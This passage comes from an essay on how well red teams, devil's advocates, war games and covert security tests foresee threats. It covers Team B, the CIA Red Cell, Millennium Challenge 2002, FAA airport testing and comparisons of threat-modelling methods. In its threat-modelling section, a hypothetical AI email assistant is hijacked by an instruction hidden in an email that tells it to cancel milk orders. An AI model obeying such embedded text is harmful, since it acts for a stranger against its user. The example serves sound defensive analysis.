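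Sources disagree about whether anyone acted on the report. The introduction to *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), excerpts published by the US defence think tank NIPP, credits the team with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks the team had little direct effect on the estimates, and that new evidence explains the revisions that seemed to follow its advice. One immediate effect may have been to make the agencies more candid. In January 1977 they issued an unusual estimate of Soviet aims which, as Bush explained in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, set out two lines of argument without trying to resolve them. The team probably had more influence outside the agencies. Someone leaked its conclusions to the press, and Podvig describes it as part of a wider campaign that helped make new American missiles possible.

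### Colby's devil's advocate

Three years before Team B, Colby had wanted a more modest challenge to the analysts. On 4 October 1973 the US agencies judged that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely. On 6 October, the day Egypt and Syria attacked, the CIA still argued in a bulletin that a military adventure "would be suicidal" for Syria's cautious president. Colby, a month into his job, accepted that the analysts' problem had been misreading the facts more than lacking them. He told Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, that the agencies needed some automatic challenge to the consensus.

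Marchio reports in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that Colby's staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts and on a paper about relations with the Soviet Union. They then interviewed senior managers, most of whom disliked making the role permanent. Some said that good analysts challenged one another anyway. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to believe. George Carver, who supervised the national estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are.

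Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought the opponents had misunderstood the purpose. He wanted the advocate to nudge analysts who had overlooked something, and didn't much care whether policymakers ever saw the result. That job required a different perspective more than great knowledge. The staff also observed in their study that the versions managers would accept were generally the ones least likely to change anything.

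In February 1975 Colby's deputy for the intelligence community proposed, as a compromise, appointing a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. In January 1975 an inquiry into the Cyprus crisis of 1974 had also recommended devil's advocacy, because analysts had again expected those involved to act reasonably. In 1982, after the agencies had argued about the technique for eight years with hardly any trials, a CIA review panel was still suggesting that someone try it on one or two subjects.

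### Assigned and sincere dissent

One of the managers' objections was that everyone knows a devil's advocate is acting, which makes the exercise artificial and pushes the advocate towards extremes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues later tested a similar idea in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared groups that contained a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone had been told to argue for it. They tried three versions of the assigned role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any of the three. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate seemed to prompt people to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

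This partly supports the managers. People probably find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know its author was assigned to make it. But Nemeth's groups were generating ideas about a problem, and nobody checked a forecast about an adversary. More original thoughts can include more wrong ones. Team B's members sincerely believed what they argued, which made them more persuasive, but they were still wrong about the Backfire.

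An agency can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can look for people who already disagree and give them time and access to the evidence. Recruiting only people who disagree in the same direction would repeat the mistake made with Team B.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

After the 1973 attack took it by surprise, Israel did set up a permanent office in its military intelligence service. The office is often called *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, says that experienced officers there criticise the service's assessments and write papers arguing against them. Their memos go straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. This arrangement addressed several of the objections that Colby's staff had heard.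 Marchio notes that the CIA's in-house journal reprinted an Israeli article about the office in 1985.

The unit's hardest test came on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Most senior Israeli officials had believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. According to later Israeli press reports, the head of the unit had sent warnings in the preceding weeks that questioned this belief. The army was still unprepared for the attack. The full texts of the warnings are not public. He may have written only that Hamas might provoke another round of fighting, as had happened many times, which would be a correct but rather vague warning. It would be remarkable if he wrote that thousands of men might break through the fence and overrun towns and army bases.

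A more specific warning came from outside the unit. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. Nobody had assigned her to disagree. She had Hamas's own plan and had watched Hamas rehearse it, so she was about as close as an analyst can get to knowing an opponent's perspective without having to imagine it. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, and her warning didn't persuade the people who needed to act.

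### The CIA Red Cell and the house in Abbottabad

The CIA created its own permanent unit two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. George Tenet, then the agency's director, asked for a "red cell" that would think unconventionally and write papers to provoke thought rather than give authoritative assessments. Micah Zenko interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams. He said in *Red Team*, a 2016 Council on Foreign Relations conference call, that the Red Cell chooses most of its own subjects and doesn't have to clear its papers with other offices, so nobody can soften them to match the agency's usual view.

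Two declassified Red Cell papers from March 2003 consider what would follow if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. He stayed, and the United States invaded Iraq within days. The papers explored a possibility, perhaps one worth considering even at odds of one in twenty, so it would be unfair to call them failed forecasts, but they can't count as successes either. Outsiders have seen only a handful of the Red Cell's reports. One of the two papers is number 107 in its series, which suggests that the Red Cell had written about a hundred reports in its first eighteen months.

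The best-known alternative assessment of the period did put numbers on its conclusions. By early 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but had no photograph of him there or recording of his voice. Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, arranged for a few analysts who had not worked on the case to look for other explanations, such as that bin Laden had moved on or that the house belonged to another fugitive.

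According to Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012), the new analysts found no better explanation than that bin Laden was living in the compound, but they were less sure of it than the CIA team. Their lowest estimate was about 40%, while the CIA's lead analyst on the case was around 95% certain. Barack Obama treated the odds as roughly even and still ordered the raid, in which commandos found and killed bin Laden.

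The 95% estimate has a Brier score of 0.0025 and the 40% estimate has one of 0.36. Lower is better, so the sceptic did far worse, but one event is weak evidence of either person's judgement. The sceptics had the same evidence as everyone else and no way to get more, so they could only weigh it differently. Their review showed the president that the case still looked fairly strong to people who had no stake in it. He might have ordered the raid without them, so it is hard to tell what their review changed.

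### Do structured techniques make analysts more accurate?

US training manuals list devil's advocacy, red cells and Team A/Team B exercises as "structured analytic techniques", alongside methods that have nothing to do with opponents. After the intelligence failures over 11 September and Iraq's supposed weapons, Congress and the agencies pushed analysts to use such techniques, apparently before anyone had tested them.

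In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of RAND, a US research institute, found that the agencies had made little systematic effort to learn whether these techniques worked. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques tended to consider a wider range of outcomes. This is mildly encouraging, but analysts may choose the techniques for questions that were already open-ended, and considering more outcomes does not necessarily make a judgement more accurate.

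David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami ran a stricter test in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They studied the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list the possible explanations and mark how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Some intelligence analysts were trained in the method and used it to judge probabilities, while others from the same intake used no set method. The trained group was slightly less accurate. The researchers then cut the error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across analysts.

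The method involves no adversary or role-play, so its failure isn't evidence against red cells, which have had no comparable trial. But the failure does show that a technique can look rigorous and spread through a profession for years without improving accuracy.

### Why nobody can compute a hit rate

Measuring how often red cells are right requires a list of their predictions, but most of their papers are secret and the agencies choose which to release. Suppose officials remember six Red Cell papers that proved correct. In this hypothetical case, six out of twelve would be an extraordinary record, but six out of 1,200 could easily be luck. To calculate precision, the share of predictions that came true, someone would need the forgotten papers as well as the famous ones. To calculate coverage, the share of surprises that were predicted, they would need a list of the surprises that no paper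 mentioned.

Some cases come from red team members' own memories, which makes the sample less reliable. Alexandra Gerber, who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, gives two examples in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026). The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international combat mission ended, and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. Her team challenged both assumptions and was right both times. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

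These are impressive calls, and I see no reason to doubt them.

 

But Gerber recalled them in 2026, when everyone knew the outcomes. A red team in a busy command must have questioned many other assumptions, and the ones that proved sound are less likely to be retold. The team also worded its claims cautiously, arguing that Afghan forces might not be capable and that Assad could prove more durable than expected. Both claims would also have fit several other outcomes.

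Gerber is most informative about whether planners used the alternatives they were given. They acknowledged both but struggled to use them. They had no process for writing a second plan without an order, and nothing required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers. Her team, which was right, seems to have had less effect than Team B, which was largely wrong but had the support of a presidential board and the newspapers.

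Even with a complete list of red cells' predictions, someone would still have to check how ordinary analysts did on the same questions. Agencies could do this themselves. The staff who reviewed Team B's criticisms in 1977 did so by going back through seventeen years of secret estimates.

### The claim that red cells widen thinking

Defenders of red cells reply that hit rate is the wrong measure. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that policymakers find ordinary intelligence reports too much like what they already read in *The Economist*. The CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries he interviewed loved the Red Cell because it made them think differently. He also says that red teams are rarely decisive. On this view, the papers about Saddam's exile succeeded if a reader noticed a possibility he had been ignoring.

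This is a reasonable aim, and Shryock had much the same one in 1974. But praise from readers is weak evidence that a red cell achieves it. People can enjoy a provocative paper, feel that it has opened their minds, and still make the decision they would have made without it. A different view can also be a worse one, as Team B's view of Soviet missiles was.

An agency could run an experiment to test whether red cell papers widen their readers' thinking. Before a paper circulates, analysts or officials would write down the outcomes they consider possible, the probability of each, and their plans. Half of them, chosen at random, would then read the paper, while the other half would spend the same time on an ordinary report or a checklist of neglected possibilities. Everyone would then revise their answers, and judges who don't know who read what would decide which of the added outcomes are plausible.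 If the papers widen thinking, their readers should add a greater number of plausible outcomes than the other group. Some should also change their plans, for instance by preparing for a partner's collapse.

The agency would have to keep the probabilities and score them later, because considering more scenarios can make people's estimates less accurate. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who worked through many scenarios could rate too many of them as likely, until their probabilities added up to more than 100%. A red cell might help its readers notice a real danger but also make them worry about several imaginary ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to prepare for each danger and whether they prepare for the real one.

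## What have war games and covert security tests foreseen?

A red cell such as the CIA's writes about what an adversary might do. In war games and covert security tests, a red team attacks a defence and somebody records whether the attack works. A defender can dismiss a provocative paper more easily than a fake bomb that got through her scanner. But a successful attack proves only that the defence has a weakness, while predicting an attack means saying who will exploit a weakness, how and when.

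Suppose the café owner asks a friend to try to break in one night, and he climbs through the kitchen window. She now knows that the window needs a lock, but not whether any burglar has noticed it. She may lose more money to a barista who pockets cash from the till than to burglars.

Mateski (2009), in *Red teaming*, lists anticipating an opponent's moves and testing a defence as separate purposes for a red team. Sandoz (2001), in *Red Teaming*, divides future threats into those that intelligence agencies have evidence for, those that available technology makes possible, and those that a clever opponent devises in response to one's own methods. In the Kosovo war, for example, Serbian forces set out decoys and switched on their air defences only occasionally, which kept the defences intact and forced NATO aircraft to bomb from heights where they were less accurate. Sandoz, who had led the red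 team in a missile-hunting experiment for US Joint Forces Command, argued that a red team should adapt in this way instead of following a script. A year and a half later, the same command ran another experiment, which became famous for being scripted.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered the exercise, which took two years to develop and cost $250 million. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and combined computer simulation at 17 sites with live manoeuvres at nine. The scenario was set in 2007. The American side, Blue, had a headquarters of 350 people and some weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to own until years later. Its opponent, Red, had 90 people and represented a country that most participants took to be Iraq or Iran. A control group ran the game and ruled on the results.

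In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructs the events from interviews with most of the senior officials. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead Red because he considered him devious. Van Riper had also played the enemy in the previous year's exercise. The controllers told him then that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where the missiles were. This time they promised him an honest contest, and Kernan said publicly that Red could win.

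Van Riper played a general who controlled the south of the country. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, parts of which the Pentagon released in 2024, Van Riper (2002) explains why he struck first. The real US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emption. Blue ships were already in the Gulf, and Blue had sent him a list of demands that expired on 27 July. He tried twice to open talks, without success. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue didn't react. Early the next morning a second group of Blue's amphibious ships came through the strait, and he decided he had no option but to attack.

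Van Riper knew that Blue would listen to his radios and phones, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. Red then fired missiles at Blue's fleet from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and rammed it with speedboats full of explosives. The ships' radar system could not handle so many attackers at once. According to Zenko, Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships. Van Riper thought the attack took five minutes, perhaps ten.

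Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to rehearse an invasion, and Kernan had scheduled their part of the exercise for a single 36-hour window, so he told the controllers to refloat the simulated ships. According to Van Riper, they still counted four ships as lost, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

Over the next few days the controllers took away most of Red's choices. They revised the rules for night operations twice, and under the last version only Blue could start a fight on land at night. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and could not fire on the aircraft that brought in Blue's troops. The director also refused to let Red use chemical weapons, because he said the character Van Riper was playing would not use them.

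Van Riper stepped down six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. In August the controllers had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands, because Blue lacked the strength to take them all. Blue also couldn't find Van Riper's character, so the controllers scripted the character's location every day until special forces killed him at the scheduled time.

The organisers admitted much of this in U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which the public did not see for about ten years. Zenko quotes a passage saying that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory.

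### Van Riper's reading and the organisers'

Van Riper concluded that the exercise had tested nothing. The command wanted to assess a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations, and he thought that only an enemy who could adapt and win would show whether it worked. He also found that Blue had fired 67 more missile interceptors than the United States would have owned by 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

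At a press conference, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, the organisers said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest (Kernan and Cash, 2002). They wanted to learn whether commanders and their staffs could plan and share information in new ways, and who won mattered little for that purpose.

Kernan also gave two reasons to doubt the sinking itself. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the virtual fleet was in full view of the shore when it would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. Technicians had also switched off some of the virtual ships' self-defence systems because the ships had started shooting at civilian ships and aircraft.

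Refloating the ships was reasonable, since a three-week exercise with thousands of troops can't stop in its first week because one side has lost. The later restrictions did more damage, because they made Blue's eventual victory worthless as evidence that its methods would beat a real enemy.

Red's victory is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A retired naval officer reassessed the losses after discovering another fault, which had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Even without the hits from those missiles, he found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. This supports Van Riper's case, but it doesn't account for the fleet being closer than its normal position over the horizon. A better check would have been to repeat the strike with the ships in their normal positions and all their defences on. Kernan himself said that the great advantage of simulation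 was being able to stop, reset and try again.

Blue's staff failed to anticipate Red's strike, a finding that does not depend on where the ships were. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, said the organisers could see the strike coming, while Blue's staff "had absolutely no idea". Blue's commander had sensed something, but the new intelligence process that was supposed to warn his staff had failed. Van Riper quotes an assessment dated 15 July, twelve days before the attack, which described Red training to hit an important American ship with missiles from the sea and the air at nearly the same moment. The staff had not used this warning.

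### What the game said about later wars

The game's foresight looks mixed when compared with the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later conflicts, although it is often credited with anticipating them. Jones, for example, writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the defeat foreshadowed the difficulties of those conflicts.

| | Attacker and target | Means | Ships lost |
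|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge (set in 2007) | A Gulf commander against a US carrier group | Missiles and manned explosive boats, all at once | 19 warships and support ships |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Iraq against a US-led coalition | Hardly any attacks at sea | No coalition warships |
| Black Sea, 2022 to 2024 | Ukraine against the Russian fleet | Missiles and remotely controlled explosive boats, over two years | Several warships, including the flagship |
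| Red Sea, 2023 to 2024 | Yemen's Houthi movement against merchant ships and US warships | Missiles, drones and explosive boats | Two merchant ships, no US warships |

In Iraq the hard part came after Baghdad fell, when insurgents attacked the occupying troops with roadside bombs and ambushes. Red used terrorists in the game, and Van Riper counted 22 successful attacks and noticed only one response from Blue, a raid on a single man. But these attacks were meant to slow an invasion, and the game ended before any long occupation. The prediction that a weaker enemy will use cheap and unexpected methods fits both the game and the war, but it would also fit most wars the United States might fight.

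The attacks in the Black Sea are a much closer match for the method, but the attacker was a country that the United States was arming, the victim was Russia, and the first sinkings came twenty years after the exercise. Explosive boats were also not a new idea in 2002, since two men in one had killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in October 2000.

In the Red Sea, American warships shot down most of what the Houthis fired at them. The weakness may never have been as bad as the game suggested, or the navy may have fixed it over the following two decades. The Houthis may also have fired too few missiles at a time to test it.

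Some people did learn from the defeat. Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, called it a disaster that taught everyone a great lesson, and he estimates he later set up at least 20 red teams in his commands. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, asked Kernan what he had learned from the game that might apply to Iraq. But Van Riper gave senior officers six copies of his report and never heard back.

### The navy's games against Japan

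A single game can easily be right or wrong by luck. Between the two world wars, students at the US Naval War College played well over a hundred campaign games against Japan. In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college that its officers had played out the war in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks near the end.

Nimitz gave this generous review fifteen years after winning the war, and he offered no list of predictions to check. If officers play enough games with enough different endings, one of them will resemble whatever happens, but that doesn't help a commander who needs to know which game to believe. Nimitz also exaggerated how much the games had foreseen, since the attack on Pearl Harbor and the range of Japan's best torpedo both surprised the fleet.

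Historians of the college credit the games with helping to persuade planners that a fleet would have to cross the Pacific in stages and seize bases on the way, which is broadly what happened. Officers who tried to rush a fleet across kept finding that it arrived worn out and far from any dockyard. An American student could learn this without thinking like a Japanese admiral, because the distances were the same whoever was playing. The kamikaze attacks, however, depended on a decision that Japanese commanders made in late 1944, when they had lost most of their trained pilots and were losing the war. It is hard to see how a student in 1930 could have reached that decision by playing Japan for a few weeks.

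Japan's navy also refloated a ship in a war game, according to *Midway* (1955), by the Japanese officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. The game was held in May 1942 to rehearse the attack on Midway Island. Okumiya rolled dice to decide the effect of an air raid by bombers based on the island, and the roll produced nine hits and sank two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three, which saved one carrier. The other stayed sunk but returned in a later part of the game.

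The next month, aircraft from American carriers sank four Japanese carriers at Midway. Aircraft based on the island didn't hit any. The war game had therefore shown a real weakness, the carriers' vulnerability to air attack, but with the wrong attacker. People often tell this story as a warning to umpires, though Ugaki had some reason to doubt that land-based bombers would score nine hits. He was still wrong to dismiss the danger to the carriers.

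### The airport red team before 11 September

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie. Its four to eight members travelled to airports and secretly tried to beat security. At the time, airlines were responsible for screening, and the FAA's local offices ran their own tests. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), local inspectors had to put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it, while the red team hid the bomb among other things, as a terrorist would.

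Even in the easier tests, screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, Congress's auditors reported in 2000. Screeners sometimes did far worse against the red team. In 1996 the team planned to send 60 suitcases with fake bombs through the X-ray screening of checked bags at Frankfurt. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), screeners missed the first 13. The team paused for a few months to let the American airlines improve, then returned with 18 more, and screeners missed all of those too. Screeners able to catch just one bag in ten would miss 31 in a row only about 4% of the time.

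The FAA had expected to fail. It wanted figures that would persuade Congress to pay for better machines, because the black-and-white X-ray images of the time made a cluttered suitcase very hard to read. The red team's measurements were useful, but they don't count as foresight because its managers already knew about the weakness.

Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the team, accused the FAA of burying its results to protect the airlines. The inspector general found no evidence of a cover-up, but did find that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence without producing any lasting improvement. The Office of Special Counsel called this gross mismanagement. Headquarters sent letters of correction to airlines, but often didn't show them to the local offices that were supposed to follow up, and didn't track whether the airlines had fixed anything.

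One cause was the team's method. The FAA could fine an airline only for failing a standardised test whose rules the screening companies knew. The red team ignored those rules to act as terrorists would, so the FAA decided it couldn't use the team's findings to support a fine.

### Failures of imagination and failures of uptake

Dzakovic says in *The Paul Revere Forum* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 "could and should have been completely avoided". The red team had shown that airport security was poor, but its main tests covered bombs in luggage, the matching of bags to passengers, and checkpoint screening. The hijackers relied on small knives and on crews trained to cooperate with hijackers. The FAA allowed passengers to carry blades shorter than four inches, so screeners who found every one of the team's fake bombs would still have let such knives through.

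After the 9/11 attacks, many people blamed a failure of imagination, meaning that nobody had thought of the danger. Mateski quotes the phrase from *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), which describes a deputy defence secretary wondering why officials had given so little thought to suicide pilots. Poor airport screening was instead a failure of uptake, because the FAA had years of test results but never acted on them effectively. If Nimitz is right, the failure to foresee the kamikaze attacks was one of imagination.

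Before September 11, 2001, someone planning a military exercise had imagined an attack very close to the suicide hijackings. The 9/11 Commission reports that NORAD, the command responsible for North American air defence, had held exercises in which aircraft served as weapons, though it assumed they would come from overseas. During planning for another exercise, someone proposed that a hijacked airliner from abroad should crash into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea as unrealistic and as a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. They had no intelligence that pointed to such an attack, and any exercise has to leave out most of the ideas people suggest.

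A more inventive red team might help an organisation that fails to imagine an attack, but it won't help one that already ignores its red team. The Commission wanted agencies to make imagination routine, and thought this would take more than finding an expert who could picture aircraft as weapons. The inspector general advised the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to adopt written procedures, set up a way to use test results to improve training and equipment, and tell the testers what had changed.

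The TSA created a process in 2015 for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system, and its covert testers submitted nine. Congress's auditors reported in 2019 that the process had formally resolved none of them as of September 2018.

### What a 95% failure rate predicts

The best-known result from the later checkpoint tests is a leaked one that ABC News reported in 2015: undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got fake explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department keeps the official rates secret. In the public summary of another round in 2017, its inspector general reported only that testers found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures.

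In the two decades after 2001, nobody brought down an airliner with a bomb carried through an American checkpoint, although a failure rate of about 95% in covert tests might suggest that such a disaster was likely. The two men who came closest to bombing flights to the United States had boarded in Paris and Amsterdam, one with explosives in his shoes and the other with them in his underwear.

The testers' figure is only the chance that a person who has a working device, knows how screening works and decides to try will get through. The chance of an attack also depends on how many such people exist and how many of them choose this route, and both numbers may be tiny. Checkpoints may also deter people who don't know how often screening fails. If so, publishing the failure rate could weaken that deterrence and make the rate a better forecast of attacks.

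These tests are still useful. A checkpoint that misses 67 of 70 weapons needs repair even if no attack is expected, because nobody can rule one out and the loss could be enormous. But the failure rate alone isn't enough to decide between repairing checkpoints and strengthening cockpit doors.

### Games about terrorism

There are almost no real cases to check games against for the attacks that governments fear most. Abhayaratne and Ackerman (2004) reviewed such games for a US defence agency in *Manned Gaming and Simulation Relating to Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and put the number of catastrophic attacks with these weapons at "essentially zero". Because records of past attacks offer so little help, there is good reason to run games, but nobody can compute their coverage or precision.

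The games they found mostly concerned what happens after an attack. Much of the evidence was 270 reports from a programme that trained 120 American cities to respond to chemical and biological terrorism. The cities wrote these reports about their own performance. The organisers of such an exercise invent the attack, so the exercise may reveal that a hospital has too few decontamination showers, but not whether anyone is planning to release nerve gas in the city.

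Abhayaratne and Ackerman warn that when people do play terrorists in games, the red team often suffers from a "mirror effect", the same mirror-imaging that misled analysts of the Soviet Union. They suggest recruiting experienced role-playing gamers, who are used to staying in character and looking for loopholes within fixed rules. However, such players might know little about terrorism or weapons, and might become self-conscious if officials were watching. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not base it on a trial.

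The nearest thing to a real case is the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had money and trained chemists, but its members released the gas by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips, and Abhayaratne and Ackerman count 12 deaths. A red team of competent engineers would probably have planned a far deadlier attack, correctly anticipating that a cult could make nerve gas but overestimating how well the cult would use it.

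A sponsor could first test its players on more common attacks. Conventional terrorism is well documented, so a red team could play a known group, list the targets and weapons it would choose over the next year, and see whether that list proves more accurate than one from analysts who had the same files and the same amount of time. If the team can't beat the analysts on car bombs, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a nerve gas attack. Beating them would justify slightly more trust, though a group that turns to nerve gas may change how it chooses targets.

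## Do attacker roles find more threats than checklists?

Computer security researchers have run similar trials with software instead of terrorists. They give teams the same description of a system, teach them different methods of threat modelling, and count the threats each team writes down. Threat modelling means working out from a system's design how someone could attack it, ideally before anyone has built it. Some of the methods are checklists and others ask the team to imagine an attacker, so these trials come closest to comparing the two directly.

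### Three methods and one email assistant

Suppose the café owner gets an AI assistant that reads her email and can send messages without her approval. It confirms bookings, orders milk and replies to suppliers. Before she switches it on, she wants to know how someone could abuse it.

STRIDE, which Microsoft uses on its own products, is a checklist method named for the initials of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) explain the steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The team draws a diagram of the outside parties, the programs, the stores of data and the flows between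 them, then asks which threats apply to each element. Outside parties get two questions each (spoofing and repudiation), stores and flows get three (tampering, disclosure and denial of service), and programs get all six. If the owner's diagram has two outside parties, one program, one mailbox and four flows, she has 25 questions to answer. A catalogue of concrete attacks helps her answer each one.

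The repudiation category might lead her to notice that if the assistant orders 400 litres of milk, nobody could show whether she or the assistant sent the order. Elevation of privilege might lead her to the scammer's trick of hiding an instruction in an email, which would let a stranger send messages in her name, but probably only if she already knows that an assistant may obey the text it reads. She ends up with a long list and little idea which items anyone would bother to exploit.

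Security Cards, from the University of Washington, is a deck of prompts in four groups: the human impact of an attack, and the attacker's motives, resources and methods. Players sort the cards in each group by how relevant and risky they seem, then brainstorm threats. A card about impact might make someone think of a customer whose violent ex-husband writes in her name to ask what time her table is booked, a threat the diagram would be unlikely to suggest. The players might equally spend twenty minutes on an implausible attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service.

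In Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University in Chicago, the team invents a particular unwelcome person. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) has the team work out the person's motives, then goals, then skills, then the steps of the attack. The café owner might invent Callum, a barista she sacked, who wants revenge and can't program but knows her suppliers. He opens an email account in the dairy's name and sends a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to cancel the weekend's milk. That plan is specific enough for her to block, but inventing Callum would not lead her to a fraudster who sends the same hidden line to ten thousand small businesses and has never heard of her café.

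All three methods are used to look for people who intend harm, so none has an obvious place for mistakes such as the assistant accidentally double-booking a table, which belong in a hazard analysis.

### The Carnegie Mellon comparison

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared these three methods in 2015 and 2016. More than 250 people took part, including newcomers to software and security, practitioners who had returned to study, and working professionals. DePaul, the University of Washington and the University of Utah taught them the methods. They worked in teams on two systems of a kind the US military uses, a drone and an aircraft maintenance application. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned a second method and applied it to the other. The researchers compared the teams' threats with a set that security professionals had identified.

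| Method | Teams in the results | Types of threat found | Agreement between teams | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Varied greatly with the team | Low | Few |
| Security Cards | 23 | The most, almost every type across all the teams | Low | Many |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A narrow subset | Highest | Fairly few |

Whether attacker roles find more threats than a checklist depends on the role. Teams prompted to consider many possible attackers found more threats than teams using the checklist, while teams that considered one attacker at a time found the narrowest range of threats. According to Mead, no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, and with some methods teams never reported certain types.

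STRIDE's results were surprisingly inconsistent, given that everyone using it works from the same list of categories. The researchers' blog post *Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016) reports that the results seemed to depend more on who was in the team and what they already knew. Perhaps people can tell from a heading such as "tampering" where to look but not what to look for, so they rely on experience.

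Whether disagreement between teams is a fault depends on how many teams there are. In an invented example, a system faces ten types of threat and every team finds four. Three teams that all find the same four add nothing to what one team would find, but if each team's four are a random draw, the three together will find about eight (10 × (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 7.8). A company that can use several teams may therefore want a method that leads them to different threats, provided someone has time to remove the false positives. With only one team, consistency is more attractive because the company at least knows what kind of list it will get. That list could still be wrong, since teams that invent attackers may agree only because they have seen the same films.

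A follow-up study suggests that the narrowness comes from relying on a few personas. In 2016 and 2017, 108 students in two introductory security courses worked in teams of three or four to apply Persona non Grata to a drone system. Their attackers included a vengeful drone engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, an angry activist and a world-famous hacker who craved recognition. The students produced 323 valid threats, many overlapping. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (Spears, 2017) describes a way to merge such a collection into a single set, using software for part of the sorting.

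The Carnegie Mellon team also combined the methods. In *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, people first brainstorm with the cards and exclude nothing. They then drop any attack for which they can't name a plausible attacker or a realistic route, and label the rest with threat types such as spoofing. It is sensible to use the attacker's role as a filter to improve precision after the cards have improved coverage, although the filter will also remove any attack whose attacker nobody in the room can imagine. At the time of the paper, the team had applied the method to one of its own practice scenarios and was still running larger pilots, so there was no evidence yet that the combination worked better than the individual methods.

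The original comparison is a single study, and the team said it wanted the results replicated before making strong claims. Two of the three universities that taught the methods had also invented one of them, and a teacher's enthusiasm can improve a method's results. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where the work took place, surveyed twelve threat modelling methods in 2018 and recommended none over the others.

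### How much STRIDE misses

Scandariato and colleagues measured STRIDE more exactly, though they did not compare it with another method. Over three years they observed 57 master's students. In the first two years, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a system for publishing newspapers online. Two security experts decided which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports.

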